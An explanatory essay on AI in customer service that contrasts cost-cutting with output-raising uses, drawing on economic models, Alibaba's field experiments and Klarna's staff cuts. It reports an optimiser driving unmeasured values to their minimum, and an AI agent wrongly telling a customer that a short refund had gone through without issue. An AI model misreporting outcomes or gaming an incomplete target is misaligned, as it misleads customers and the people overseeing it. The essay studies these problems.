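# What is lost when AI is used to cut costs rather than to raise output

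## Cutting costs and raising output: the two aims and why they can fail differently

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) with two broad aims. Some want the same work for less money. For example, a phone company might put a chatbot in front of its call centre so that it can employ fewer people there. Others want more or better work from the people and money they already have. The same company might give its call-centre staff a program that finds the answer while the customer is still talking. Both uses may rely on the same AI model, but managers judge their success by different measures, so the definitions here are based on those measures. A *cost-cutting deployment* is a use of AI whose main measure of success is lower spending on the same service. An *output-expanding deployment* is one whose main measure of success is more or better service from the same staff or budget.

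Most deployments mix the two aims. A hospital may automate paperwork to give nurses more time with patients, and then leave the next few nursing vacancies unfilled. One rough test is whether staff spend the saved hours on the people they serve or the organisation stops paying for those hours. The answer can change from one budget year to the next.

Projects with either aim can fail. A team that counts output, for example, can fill a website with articles nobody reads. But a project meant to raise output has to produce extra service that somebody receives, so when the tool is poor, the expected gain usually doesn't happen. A cost-cutting project shows savings in the accounts within weeks, even if the service gets worse, and the people who could notice the decline are often outside the organisation. This difference is the main reason to suspect that cost cutting has its own kinds of failure.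 Economists had a theory of this problem decades before useful chatbots existed.

### Proxies, and who pays for what they leave out

Nobody can directly measure whether a call centre treats its customers well, so managers use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, such as call length in place of solved problems. For AI in customer service, the proxy that matters most is the *containment rate*, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human. This rate rises when a customer gets the right answer, but also when a customer gives up in frustration.

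*Escalation* is the handover of a conversation or case from an AI system to a person. Fewer escalations mean higher containment, which a manager can achieve by improving the AI's answers or by hiding the button for reaching a person. Counting *repeat contacts* (a customer coming back about the same problem within a set time, which some studies call a retrial) partly distinguishes the two, but it misses customers who still have the problem and don't come back.

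Research has a similar gap. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from 2023 to early 2025 on evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Technical measures such as accuracy and speed appeared in 83% of the papers. Measures of users' experience, such as trust and usability, appeared in 30%, as did economic measures. Only 5% followed a system over time, which is necessary to detect repeat contacts. The review also cites an estimate that repeat contacts, abandoned purchases and customer ratings routinely worsen by 15 to 40% in retail deployments. That estimate is second-hand and comes with no account of how it was measured, so it deserves little weight.

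Somebody still bears whatever the proxy leaves out. *Risk transfer* means moving the burden of errors, delays or uncertainty from the organisation to customers, patients or workers. Suppose a health insurer's software wrongly refuses a *prior authorization*, the insurer's approval that a doctor must obtain before the plan covers a treatment. The patient then waits, pays for the treatment or goes without it. Lost time is probably the most common form of risk transfer and the easiest to overlook, because nobody bills for it. USC News' *Why Is Customer Service So Bad?* estimates that American consumers each spend 13 hours a year in call queues, time worth about $38 billion in total. A third of complaining customers have to call at least twice.

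These harms have different causes, which matters for predicting how they will change. In a *capability failure*, the system could not do the task well enough, such as when it misread the refund policy. In an *objective failure*, the system, or the people using it, met a target that left out something important. Capability failures should become less common as AI improves, but objective failures won't necessarily, and some get worse.

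If a system would still cause harm when it made no mistakes, the harm comes from the task its owners set. The Conversation's *Why bad customer service won't improve anytime soon* describes call-centre software that judges a caller's anger from the tone and pace of the voice. Callers who seem angry enough to take their business elsewhere get an experienced operator. If the software judged anger perfectly, a calm caller with a valid claim would be even less likely to get a refund.

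Many cases involve both a capability failure and an objective failure. When a chatbot gives a fifth of its customers wrong answers, each one is a capability failure. If the firm knew about the errors and went ahead because they cost it nothing, that decision is an objective failure. A better chatbot would fix the errors, but the firm would still be willing to accept errors that cost it nothing.

### An invented example

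The numbers in this example are invented. They only show how a good-looking proxy, a real saving and a larger loss can sit together.

A firm's customers have 100 problems. With all-human service, staff solve all of them in 120 contacts, since some people have to call twice. Each contact takes the customer 10 minutes and costs the firm $8, for a total of $960.

The firm then has every customer start with an AI chat, which costs $0.50 and takes 10 minutes per customer. The chat solves 50 problems. Another 30 customers persist until they reach a human, which takes 36 contacts at $8 and 10 minutes each. The remaining 20 give up. The firm now pays $50 for the AI and $288 for staff, a total of $338, which is a cut of about 65%. It reports 70% containment because 70 of the 100 customers never reached a person. Neither the cost cut nor the containment rate shows that solved problems have dropped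 from 100 to 80.

Whether the switch was worth making overall depends on the customers' costs as well as the firm's. Suppose customers' time is worth $20 an hour and each unsolved problem costs them $40. Under all-human service, customers spend 1,200 minutes, worth $400, which brings the total cost to the firm and its customers to $1,360. Under the AI-first service, they spend 1,360 minutes, worth about $453, and lose $800 on the 20 unsolved problems, which brings the total to about $1,591. The switch saves the firm $622 but leaves its customers about $853 worse off.

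The result depends heavily on the $40 figure. If each unsolved problem costs less than about $28, the switch lowers total cost, even with a fifth of the customers giving up. A lost loyalty-card number presumably costs well under $28, while a wrongly refused refund often costs well over that.

Suppose the AI stays the same and only the handover changes, so that the 20 people who gave up reach a human instead, at the same average of 1.2 contacts each.

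| | All human | AI first, 20 give up | AI first, easy handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Containment rate | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Firm's spending | $960 | $338 | $530 |
| Customers' time | $400 | $453 | $533 |
| Loss from unsolved problems | $0 | $800 | $0 |
| Total cost | $1,360 | $1,591 | $1,063 |

The easy handover is better by a wide margin, even though the AI still fails on half the cases it receives. Yet a manager whose bonus depends on spending or containment would turn it down, because it costs the firm $192 more and lowers containment from 70% to 50%. Turning it down saves the firm that $192 but costs its customers $720 (the $800 in losses, less the $80 of extra time they would have spent getting through). So most of the avoidable damage in the middle column is an objective failure.

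The AI's capability also matters. If the AI had solved 70 problems instead of 50, with the other 30 going to staff as before, the total would have been about $791, the best result of all. The firm's own figures would still have been $338 and 70% containment, the same as in the bad case, so the firm could not have told the two cases apart from those figures alone.

### Why a sensible provider cuts too far

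A 1997 paper about prisons, *The Proper Scope of Government*, offers a reason why a competent, law-abiding firm might take the $192. In it, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. They start from the premise that no contract can list every way a service might get worse, so a contractor can, for instance, hire cheaper guards without breaching the contract.

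In their model the provider can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The quality of the service, meaning its benefit to society in dollars, is

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

and the cost of running it is

C = C₀ − c(e).

The basic service in the contract has quality B₀ and cost C₀. Cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) in costs but lowers quality by b(e). Quality effort i produces a gain of β(i), net of the improvement's cost. Each unit of either kind of effort costs the provider one dollar.

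The best choice for everyone is to keep cutting until the last unit of effort brings in just what it costs, with the damage counted:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The prime mark stands for the change that one more unit of effort brings. A contractor who keeps the savings, and does not bear the damage, stops somewhere else:

c′(e) = 1

Each further unit of effort saves less than the one before it, so a contractor who doesn't count the damage stops later than would be best for everyone together. Suppose a unit of effort costs the contractor $1, saves it $1.20 and does 50 cents of damage. The contractor gains 20 cents and goes ahead, without malice or miscalculation. Everyone together loses 30 cents, because the saving is worth only 70 cents once the damage is subtracted.

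The contractor also puts too little effort into improving quality. It can cut costs without asking anybody, but gets paid for an improvement only if the government agrees to pay. In Hart and colleagues' model they split the gain, so the contractor stops at β′(i)/2 = 1. A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change and may be replaceable once the idea is known, and so has weak incentives to cut costs or improve quality. In the model, the contractor is therefore always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower than the public service's. Contractors are the better choice when cost cuts do little harm to quality. The public service is better when the harm is nearly as large as the saving and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have almost as much reason as contractors to make them.

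The model does not include AI, so applying it to AI is an inference. The contractor's position carries over to a firm (or a department head with a budget) that keeps the savings, can change the service without asking the people who use it, and has promised them only something vague like "support". A better AI system makes fewer errors, which shrinks b(e), and if b(e) vanished the contractor's choice would be the best choice for everyone. This optimistic view of AI progress seems right for capability failures, but better AI does not prevent damage that the provider's savings depend on, as with the 20 customers who gave up. Hart and colleagues also assume that a cost cut never destroys more than it saves, so their model excludes cases as bad as the invented firm, which saves $192 by costing its customers $720.

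### Rewarding what can be counted

Within an organisation, targets and bonuses can produce the same result. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Its leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and drill pupils for the test instead. Factory piece rates raise the same worry, that workers will increase volume at the expense of quality. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention towards the measured tasks and away from the others.

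One of their results concerns a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless if the builder ignores the unmeasured part. Then the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even though the homeowner wants the work done on time. Any bonus, however small, would lead the builder to put all effort into finishing on time. The builder will still do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee, and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

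The argument depends heavily on that last assumption, that people do some decent work without a bonus for it. In practice, a bonus draws some attention away from other tasks rather than all of it, and the more general result is easier to use: the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. A bonus for short calls is much more dangerous when nobody checks whether the caller's problem was solved. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. That fits a division in which AI takes the routine questions and human staff take the rest, with no call-length target.

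Human customer service agents on a bad bonus scheme may still help a customer because they are decent. Software tuned to the metric behind those bonuses lacks that safeguard unless its developers build one in, as the developers of current chatbots try to do.

### Optimising an incomplete target

AI researchers have since taken up the economists' problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats designing an AI system's objective as closely similar to drafting a contract. In both, someone has to translate a goal into rules that steer another's behaviour, and part of the goal gets lost. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when that loss is serious.

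In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and the AI's target includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. The AI keeps raising its target as far as the resources allow. Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the target ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the target.

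That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee disaster. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or make the world worse than any given level. Second, an attribute omitted from the target must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete target eventually drives the overall value below any chosen level. Without the first condition, harm is no longer guaranteed.

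When a system optimizes only some of what matters, results often improve before they get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system optimizes only ad revenue and engagement quality, overall value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Optimizing any other pair also ends in a loss. If customer service behaves at all like this, a three-month pilot can succeed even though the full roll-out later fails.

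The theorem holds whatever optimisation method the AI uses, so a more capable system is no protection and may do the damage sooner. Two remedies work in the model. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the target is a real gain, though that is hard to do without knowing what they are. The other is for people to regularly revise the target to include whatever currently matters most. Revision works as long as the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. The theorem's conditions also imply a third protection, which is to limit how far an omitted attribute can fall and therefore how much damage can result. A binding rule that every customer can reach a person within ten minutes would set such a limit.

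It is uncertain how much of this applies to an actual call centre. The theorem is about optimisation that continues indefinitely, whereas companies stop optimising, get distracted and change managers. It also doesn't show how far along the curve a particular firm is.

### What cost cutting has going for it

Lower costs are a large part of why ordinary people can afford things. Suppose the firm in the invented example passed its whole $622 saving on to its 100 customers, cutting the price by $6.22 each. Counting their time as well, the 50 customers whose problems the AI solved would each be nearly $7 better off. The 30 who persisted until they reached a human would each be almost $3 better off, and the 20 who gave up would each lose about $33. Four in five customers would gain, and many people would knowingly accept that risk for a lower price, as they do when they choose a budget airline.

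Access is another benefit. A chatbot that costs 50 cents a customer can answer at three in the morning. It can also take questions that nobody would have paid $8 to have answered, and that would realistically have gone unanswered without it. A public agency that spends less on routine enquiries can also put more staff on hard cases. If it uses the savings that way, the cost cut indirectly raises output.

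The saving also has to be large enough to matter. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for advances that displace workers without much gain in productivity or quality of service. An account of their work by MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, gives self-checkout kiosks and automated phone service as examples. If software does an $8 job for $7.50, the worker loses the whole job, and only 50 cents is left for lower prices or new work elsewhere. The invented chatbot does an $8 job for 50 cents, so it looks much better on the firm's books, but it is worse than a so-so technology once the customers' losses are counted.

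Minimising cost doesn't by itself mean getting rid of everyone, either. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that decides how accurate an AI system to pay for. Each step towards perfect accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest choice is often to let AI do part of a task and keep people for the rest. They applied the model to 420 visual tasks across 263 occupations. When each firm deployed its own system, automation paid for itself on about 11% of the wages that go to such tasks, mostly through partial automation. That figure rises sharply when firms across the economy split the cost of a system. But the model takes the accuracy each task requires from a survey of workers and other experts. A firm that doesn't pay for its own errors has reason to accept less accuracy, which makes more automation look cheap.

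### When customers can push back

Competition can make a provider take into account the damage that its cost cutting does to quality. In Hart and colleagues' ideal case, customers buy the service directly, can judge its quality, and have many suppliers at every level of quality. A supplier that lowers quality by b(e) then has to lower its price by the same amount, so it cuts costs exactly as far as it should. They thought customers could judge the quality of most goods and plausibly of education, but probably not of health care.

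Reputation can also give companies some reason to maintain quality when buyers can't judge it in advance but find out quickly and tell others. This works less well for customer support, because people sign a phone contract without knowing how the company handles complaints, and most never need to know. Those who do find out may still have a year left on the contract.

In such markets the hassle can be profitable. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) analyses tiered complaint systems, where the first person a customer reaches has little authority to pay out and only a manager can offer more. Some customers with smaller claims don't bother to escalate, and the firm keeps the money. The tiers also put off people with bogus claims, which is a fair reason to have them. This counts in the firm's favour in the invented example, because if the 20 who gave up had little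 at stake, or no valid claim, their average loss might well be under $28.

But how long someone persists with a complaint doesn't reliably show how much they have at stake. The Conversation's article, which explains this research for general readers, notes that online complaint processes are harder for older people, and that African American and Latino customers are less inclined to complain than college-educated white customers. It treats chatbots and phone menus as deterring customers in the same way as powerless first-tier agents. It dates the figure of 13 hours a year to 2013, so firms were using up their customers' time well before they had capable AI. The article also says tiered systems are more likely where competition is weak, as with internet providers, airlines and cable companies.

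The pressure is weakest where the person harmed didn't choose the provider. Many American patients have the insurer their employer picked. Someone claiming a public benefit has one agency to deal with, and a worker whose hours or pay are set by an algorithm usually can't see what it was designed to minimise. In those settings, the provider takes the damage into account only if a regulator, a court or a contract requires it.

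## Alibaba's two experiments: AI that helps agents and AI that replaces them in the chat

Economic theory can explain why a service might get worse while its costs and speed improve, but not how large the loss is. Two experiments at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, give some numbers. Both ran in 2024 in the customer service of Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, where workers answer customers in text chats. In one, an AI assistant suggested messages to the workers, who decided what to send. In the other, an AI agent wrote to customers while a worker supervised. Alibaba randomly chose which workers got the AI, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

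### An assistant for human workers

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the four-week test of the assistant in January and February 2024. The test involved 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job, who handled questions about refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees. Roughly half of them got the assistant, which showed them a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution that they could send with one click, edit or ignore. Workers with access used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of them never used one.

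Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1% and raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, from an average of 3.46. These effects are small, but most workers hardly used the tool. To estimate the effect of using it, Ni and colleagues essentially divided the effect of access by the extra use that access caused. For ratings, dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives a gain of 0.184 points for a worker who goes from never using the assistant to using it in every chat. The same method gives a 4.1% cut in chat length. The method assumes that access made no difference to workers who ignored the suggestions, and a check of workers who never used any showed no sign of an effect.

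Customers also had less to do, writing shorter messages and uploading fewer pictures when the worker used the assistant. But they came back about the same problem just as often. About 38% of chats led to a repeat contact within three days, and the estimated effect of access to the assistant on that share was zero, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules on what workers may offer, which stayed the same. The assistant could help a worker refuse a refund faster and more politely, but the worker still couldn't grant a refund that the rules didn't allow.

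### Novices and experts

The effects differed greatly between workers, which the averages don't show. Ni and colleagues sorted the workers into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the test. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.812 points in the lowest fifth and lowered them by 0.283 points in the highest. Repeat contacts in the highest fifth rose by 0.9 percentage points.

The assistant helped weak workers but made the best ones worse. Taobao's workers handle almost three chats at once, and the best ones apparently spent longer with their other customers once a suggestion had got a chat going. With full use of the assistant, they spent an estimated 27% more time away from a given chat (the statistical evidence for this is weak) and replied an estimated 9% more slowly. The share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Ni and colleagues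 found little support for two other explanations, that the best workers got worse suggestions or that they had a heavier load.

Part of this pattern may be due to luck. Some of the workers with the highest ratings in those four weeks were lucky, and their ratings would have fallen afterwards even without AI, while unlucky workers' ratings would have risen. Comparing each fifth with workers in the same fifth who had no assistant would remove this problem, but the controls listed with the results include day-to-day changes common to all workers and none specific to each fifth. The estimated gain for the lowest fifth, 0.812, is also suspiciously close to those workers' before-and-after rise, 0.797, and is about twenty times the average effect. The slower replies and quick repeat contacts are better evidence of harm to the best workers, because Ni and colleagues didn't use those measures to sort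 workers into fifths.

An earlier study at another company found a similar split. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, at a large firm that sells business software to small American companies. The firm introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Except in a small randomized pilot, managers decided who got it when, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than Alibaba's. But because the start was staggered, the study could compare workers who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

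With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems an hour, up from 1.97 to about 2.27. The average chat, which had lasted 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter. The share of problems solved, which started at 82%, and customer satisfaction showed no clear change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and their solution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The researchers checked whether luck in the earlier months could explain the pattern and found no strong sign that it did.

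The split probably arose because the assistant's developers gave extra weight to the best workers' chats when they trained it. Its suggestions therefore gave novices expert advice but gave experts only a version of what they already did. The best workers' chats got slightly worse when they followed the suggestions, yet they followed more of them over time, perhaps because accepting an adequate answer took less effort than writing a good one.

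On average, the same staff got somewhat more done with either assistant, without a clear loss of quality. Neither study tracked whether the firms later used that gain to improve service or to cut payroll.

### An AI agent under supervision

In August 2024 Alibaba tested a bigger change. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers and their 680,676 chats that month. For the first two weeks everybody worked as usual. From August 15 to 31, an AI agent took some of the chats of 302 workers, while the other 345 continued without it.

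Alibaba's system labelled a chat AI-eligible if it concerned a standard problem that the AI agent could in principle resolve alone, and AI-ineligible otherwise. Only 5.8% of chats were AI-eligible. The system labelled chats in both groups, so Wang and colleagues could compare how chats about the same kind of problem went with and without the AI. The AI agent inferred the customer's problem from their orders and earlier chats, asked questions, and followed the same decision trees as the human workers. A worker supervised each of its chats, usually while handling ordinary chats.

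Because a busy supervisor can't watch everything, Alibaba also used two algorithms to monitor the AI agent's chats. One looked for wording that suggested frustration. The other checked whether the customer's request had moved beyond what the AI agent could handle. When either flagged a chat, the system handed it to the supervisor. Wang and colleagues call these handovers *emotional* and *technical* escalations, respectively. Supervisors could also step in without an alert, and whenever they took over, they finished the chat themselves.

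Alibaba paid the workers, who were freelancers, by the chat. For AI-ineligible chats, it multiplied that pay by a quality bonus. For AI-eligible chats, it apparently paid by volume alone, whether the AI agent or the worker did the work. A supervisor would then earn as much for a chat the AI agent finished badly as for one they stepped in to fix, and stepping in would leave them less time for other chats.

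With the AI agent, ratings of AI-eligible chats fell by 0.412 points, and the chats got about 15.5% shorter. Chats that the AI agent finished alone were about 48% shorter. Wang and colleagues report these reductions as 16.8% and 64.6%, but those figures are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which convert to the percentages given here.

Repeat contacts within seven days did not clearly change, though a small increase seems more likely than none. The main estimate for AI-eligible chats was a rise of 2.3 percentage points, give or take about 3. A check with hourly instead of daily data showed a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

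To find out where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the AI agent's chats with similar chats from the group without the agent. They matched on the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message, and the customer's and worker's history, among other things. Chat lengths in the table are converted in the same way.

| How the chat went | Share of the AI agent's chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
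|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.858 |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor stepped in without an alarm | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

Surprisingly, ratings fell by 0.858 points in the chats that the AI agent finished alone. That is nearly half the gap of about 1.8 points that initially separated the best and worst fifths of workers in the experiment with the assistant. These chats seemed successful because no alarm went off, no supervisor stepped in, and customers came back no more often than usual. Yet, weighted by their share of chats, they account for roughly two-thirds of the ratings lost on AI-eligible chats.

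Wang and colleagues think the AI agent solved these problems about as well as people did, but in a style that customers liked less. That may be right, but repeat contacts don't include customers who give up, so some of the customers the AI agent served may have left without a solution.

### Why late handovers failed

When a person took over because the AI agent had run into a problem it couldn't handle, customers gave the same ratings, and came back as often, as if a person had handled the whole chat. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a customer's refund came up about 8% short. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. After three exchanges a worker took over, found a service fee that the customer hadn't claimed, and refunded it. The customer ended the chat with thanks.

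Emotional escalations went much worse, and the main reason seems to be that they came late in the chat. The frustration alarm tended to go off after the customer had been through several useless exchanges. Technical escalations came much earlier, as did the cases where supervisors stepped in without an alarm.

Workers also put less effort into these late takeovers. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after a technical escalation. Wang and colleagues had a language model score the transcripts, and its scores agreed well with those of human raters on a sample. Workers who took over after a frustration alarm scored lower on seeking information, offering solutions and taking the initiative, though not on empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that people try less hard when a chat looks beyond saving. The pay scheme may have made this worse, since an angry customer takes longer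 for the same fee, but the study didn't test that.

The cases where supervisors stepped in without an alarm fit the timing explanation. Repeat contacts fell by 3.2 points after those takeovers but rose by 6 points after emotional escalations, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The two ratings estimates each rest on fewer than 450 rated chats, including the matched ones, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

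Alibaba didn't randomise when handovers happened, though, which weakens the case. The matched chats started out alike, but the emotional escalations are by definition chats that went wrong, while their matches include many that went fine. Some customers in the escalated chats would have been just as angry with a human, so the AI agent and the late handover probably caused only part of the 0.928-point drop. Supervisors may also have stepped in mainly where they saw a good chance of success.

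Some other research supports this. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI suggestions generally helped in online chats but did poorly when the customer was recovering from an earlier service failure. They also cite a study of voice-based AI in a call centre, which reduced complaints in some cases, but when it misunderstood callers, more of them wanted a human and outcomes got worse. Some customers seem to anticipate the problem. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites work by Kagan and colleagues on people's reluctance to start with an imperfect chatbot that may have to transfer them later.

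### What speed and repeat contacts miss

A company could reasonably judge an AI agent by its speed and its repeat contacts, which it would track because a chat can be short without solving anything. At Alibaba, these two measures would have shown AI-eligible chats that were 15.5% shorter, with perhaps a small rise in repeat contacts. Repeat contacts rose clearly only among emotional escalations, by 6 points. Those were 8.6% of the AI agent's chats, so they added only about half a point to the average.

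Most of the drop in ratings came from chats that would have looked excellent on this scorecard, because they were about half the usual length and led to no more repeat contacts than usual. The containment rate would have been just as misleading, since all of these chats ended without a human stepping in.

Even a manager who tracked ratings would have missed the loss by looking only at the average over all chats, which didn't change significantly (the estimate was a rise of 0.055 points). The manager would have had to look at the ratings of AI-eligible chats separately.

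Alibaba had all of these data, but the study doesn't explain how the company weighed them. It gave the AI agent to all workers from September 1, the day after the test ended, before the seven-day count of repeat contacts could have been complete.

### The chats left to people

The average held up because customers whose chats stayed with people got slightly better service. Workers who supervised the AI agent got ratings 0.091 points higher on chats that were ineligible for AI, and those chats became 1.8% shorter. These workers switched to other chats less often and were away from each customer for about six seconds less. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI agent had relieved them of some of their workload, so they could give more attention to the chats that needed a person.

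A gain of 0.091 points is small, but it applied to 94% of chats, so it adds about 0.086 points to the overall average rating. The loss on AI-eligible chats subtracts about 0.024. Judged by ratings alone, Alibaba's customers as a group may well have been better off, even though those who got the AI agent were considerably worse off.

This gain depended on how workers used the time they saved. During the test, workers with the AI agent had no more chats open at once than the others, so they could spend that time on their remaining customers. A company trying to cut costs might instead give each worker more chats or employ fewer workers. The gain would then probably shrink or disappear, while the loss on the AI agent's chats would remain. The experiment didn't test this, but its results suggest that the same AI agent could leave customers better or worse off on average, depending on how the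 company uses the saved time.

It also complicates the obvious remedy for late handovers, which is to assign some workers only to supervise the AI agent. Wang and colleagues expect these specialists to notice frustration sooner. But the specialists would spend their days with customers the AI agent had already annoyed, and they might lose touch with ordinary service work. The benefit to AI-ineligible chats would also be at risk, since it came from workers who did both jobs. Detecting early frustration better would avoid this trade-off, as long as the company was willing to pay for more human takeovers.

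### What the experiments leave open

Alibaba's two experiments varied what the AI did. Neither compared managers told to save money with managers told to improve service, so neither shows directly that a cost-cutting aim makes service worse. But replacing the person in the chat had a drawback that helping the person did not, at least on average, and this matters because cost cutting usually pushes companies towards replacement. Even this comparison is loose, since the two tests covered different workers and different kinds of problem. For instance, many of the chats that the AI agent finished alone were about payments, while the assistant dealt with refunds and other after-sales questions.

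Customers also rated only about 15% of chats in the first experiment and 17% in the second. They were about equally likely to leave a rating with or without the AI, which makes the comparison fairer, but those who left none may have felt differently. The AI agent's test lasted 17 days, too short to show whether unhappy customers shop elsewhere.

Alibaba developed the assistant in 2023 and the AI agent in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. A current model would presumably need fewer technical escalations, which were the largest group and were clearly failures of capability. It might also detect frustration earlier and write replies that customers like better.

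Newer AI agents can also do more on their own, so each decision matters more. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* describes an unsolved design problem for agents that can carry out a customer's request directly in the company's systems. Before taking an action they can't undo, these agents have to choose whether to go ahead, ask the customer a question or reason for longer. The last two options are safer but take more time or computing, so a company that measures only speed and cost has an incentive to use them too rarely, however good the model is.

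## Klarna and other companies that cut staff for AI and then rehired

Alibaba's experiments measured how AI affected service, but not what happens when a company uses it to save money. The best-known company to have done so is Klarna, a Swedish bank that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In 2024 Klarna announced that a chatbot was doing the work of 700 people. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality.

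Klarna shrank mainly by not replacing people who left, and it relies on outside firms for customer service. Its chatbot was doing more work after the company's supposed retreat from AI than before it. The popular story that Klarna dismissed 700 employees, found that the chatbot couldn't do their jobs and gave up on AI is mostly wrong.

### The claims of February 2024

The chatbot runs on technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. After its first month, Klarna published a set of results that OpenAI repeats in its own account of the project:

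- The chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
- It was doing the work of 700 full-time agents.
- Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.
- Repeat inquiries were down 25%.
- Customer satisfaction was on par with that of human agents.
- Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

If these figures are right, customers gained too. Nine minutes saved on each of 2.3 million chats comes to about 345,000 hours in a month. But unlike Alibaba, Klarna didn't randomly decide who got the AI. If the chatbot took mostly easy questions, its times and ratings would compare well with those of human agents even if it was no better at the job.

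The figure of 700 agents is an estimate of workload that depends on how Klarna converted chats into jobs. At 160 hours a month each, 700 agents would have just under 3 minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. That fits the old 11-minute average only if each agent handled almost four chats at once, or if much of the 11 minutes was waiting.

The 25% drop in repeat inquiries is the most interesting claim, because many customers would tend to come back if the chatbot ended conversations quickly without solving their problems. But the drop could be from 40% of customers to 30%, or from 4% to 3%, and it leaves out customers who gave up.

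It is also unclear how many of the chats the AI finished. Gergely Orosz, a tech writer who discussed the announcement in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*, tried the chatbot and found it "underwhelming", according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). It recited Klarna's documentation accurately and quickly passed him on to a person. He called it basically a filter in front of customer support. If Klarna counted chats like his among the two-thirds, the AI finished less than two-thirds of chats without a person.

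### How Klarna got smaller

Klarna laid off about 700 people, nearly 10% of its 7,000 employees, in May 2022, as Silicon Canals noted. The chatbot arrived almost two years later. The two figures of 700 are unrelated, though the coincidence may have helped the popular story spread.

The table combines year-end staff numbers from Klarna's share prospectus, which Banking Dive reported, with costs that Fintech Takes took from the same document.

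| Year | Employees at year end | Customer service and operations costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | $287 million |
| 2023 | 4,352 | $240 million |
| 2024 | 3,422 | $203 million |

Costs fell by 16% in 2023, before the chatbot existed, and by 15% in 2024, when it ran for most of the year. Fintech Takes concluded that generative AI may have contributed less than Klarna's publicity suggested. That seems right, although the first savings are usually the easiest, so costs might have fallen more slowly in 2024 without the chatbot. The 2024 drop of $37 million is close to the $40 million Klarna had predicted, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, because costs had dropped by $47 million the year before.

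By December 2024 Klarna had hired nobody for about a year. Siemiatkowski said that headcount had fallen by 22%, mostly because Klarna didn't replace people who left. He also told Bloomberg Television that employees would get some of the savings through faster pay rises (Fortune, 2024).

Attrition can shrink a company quickly without layoffs. In 2025, 740 people left Klarna, or 22% of its staff. At that annual rate, a company that replaced no one would shrink to half its size in under three years.

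However, these headcounts are a poor measure of customer service jobs. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* explains that the company outsources its customer service and counts the agents as its suppliers' workers. If a supplier needed fewer agents because of the chatbot, those job losses wouldn't appear in Klarna's headcount.

### The change of course in 2025

In February 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job that humans do. In May he told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised its customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna would now make sure customers could always reach a human.

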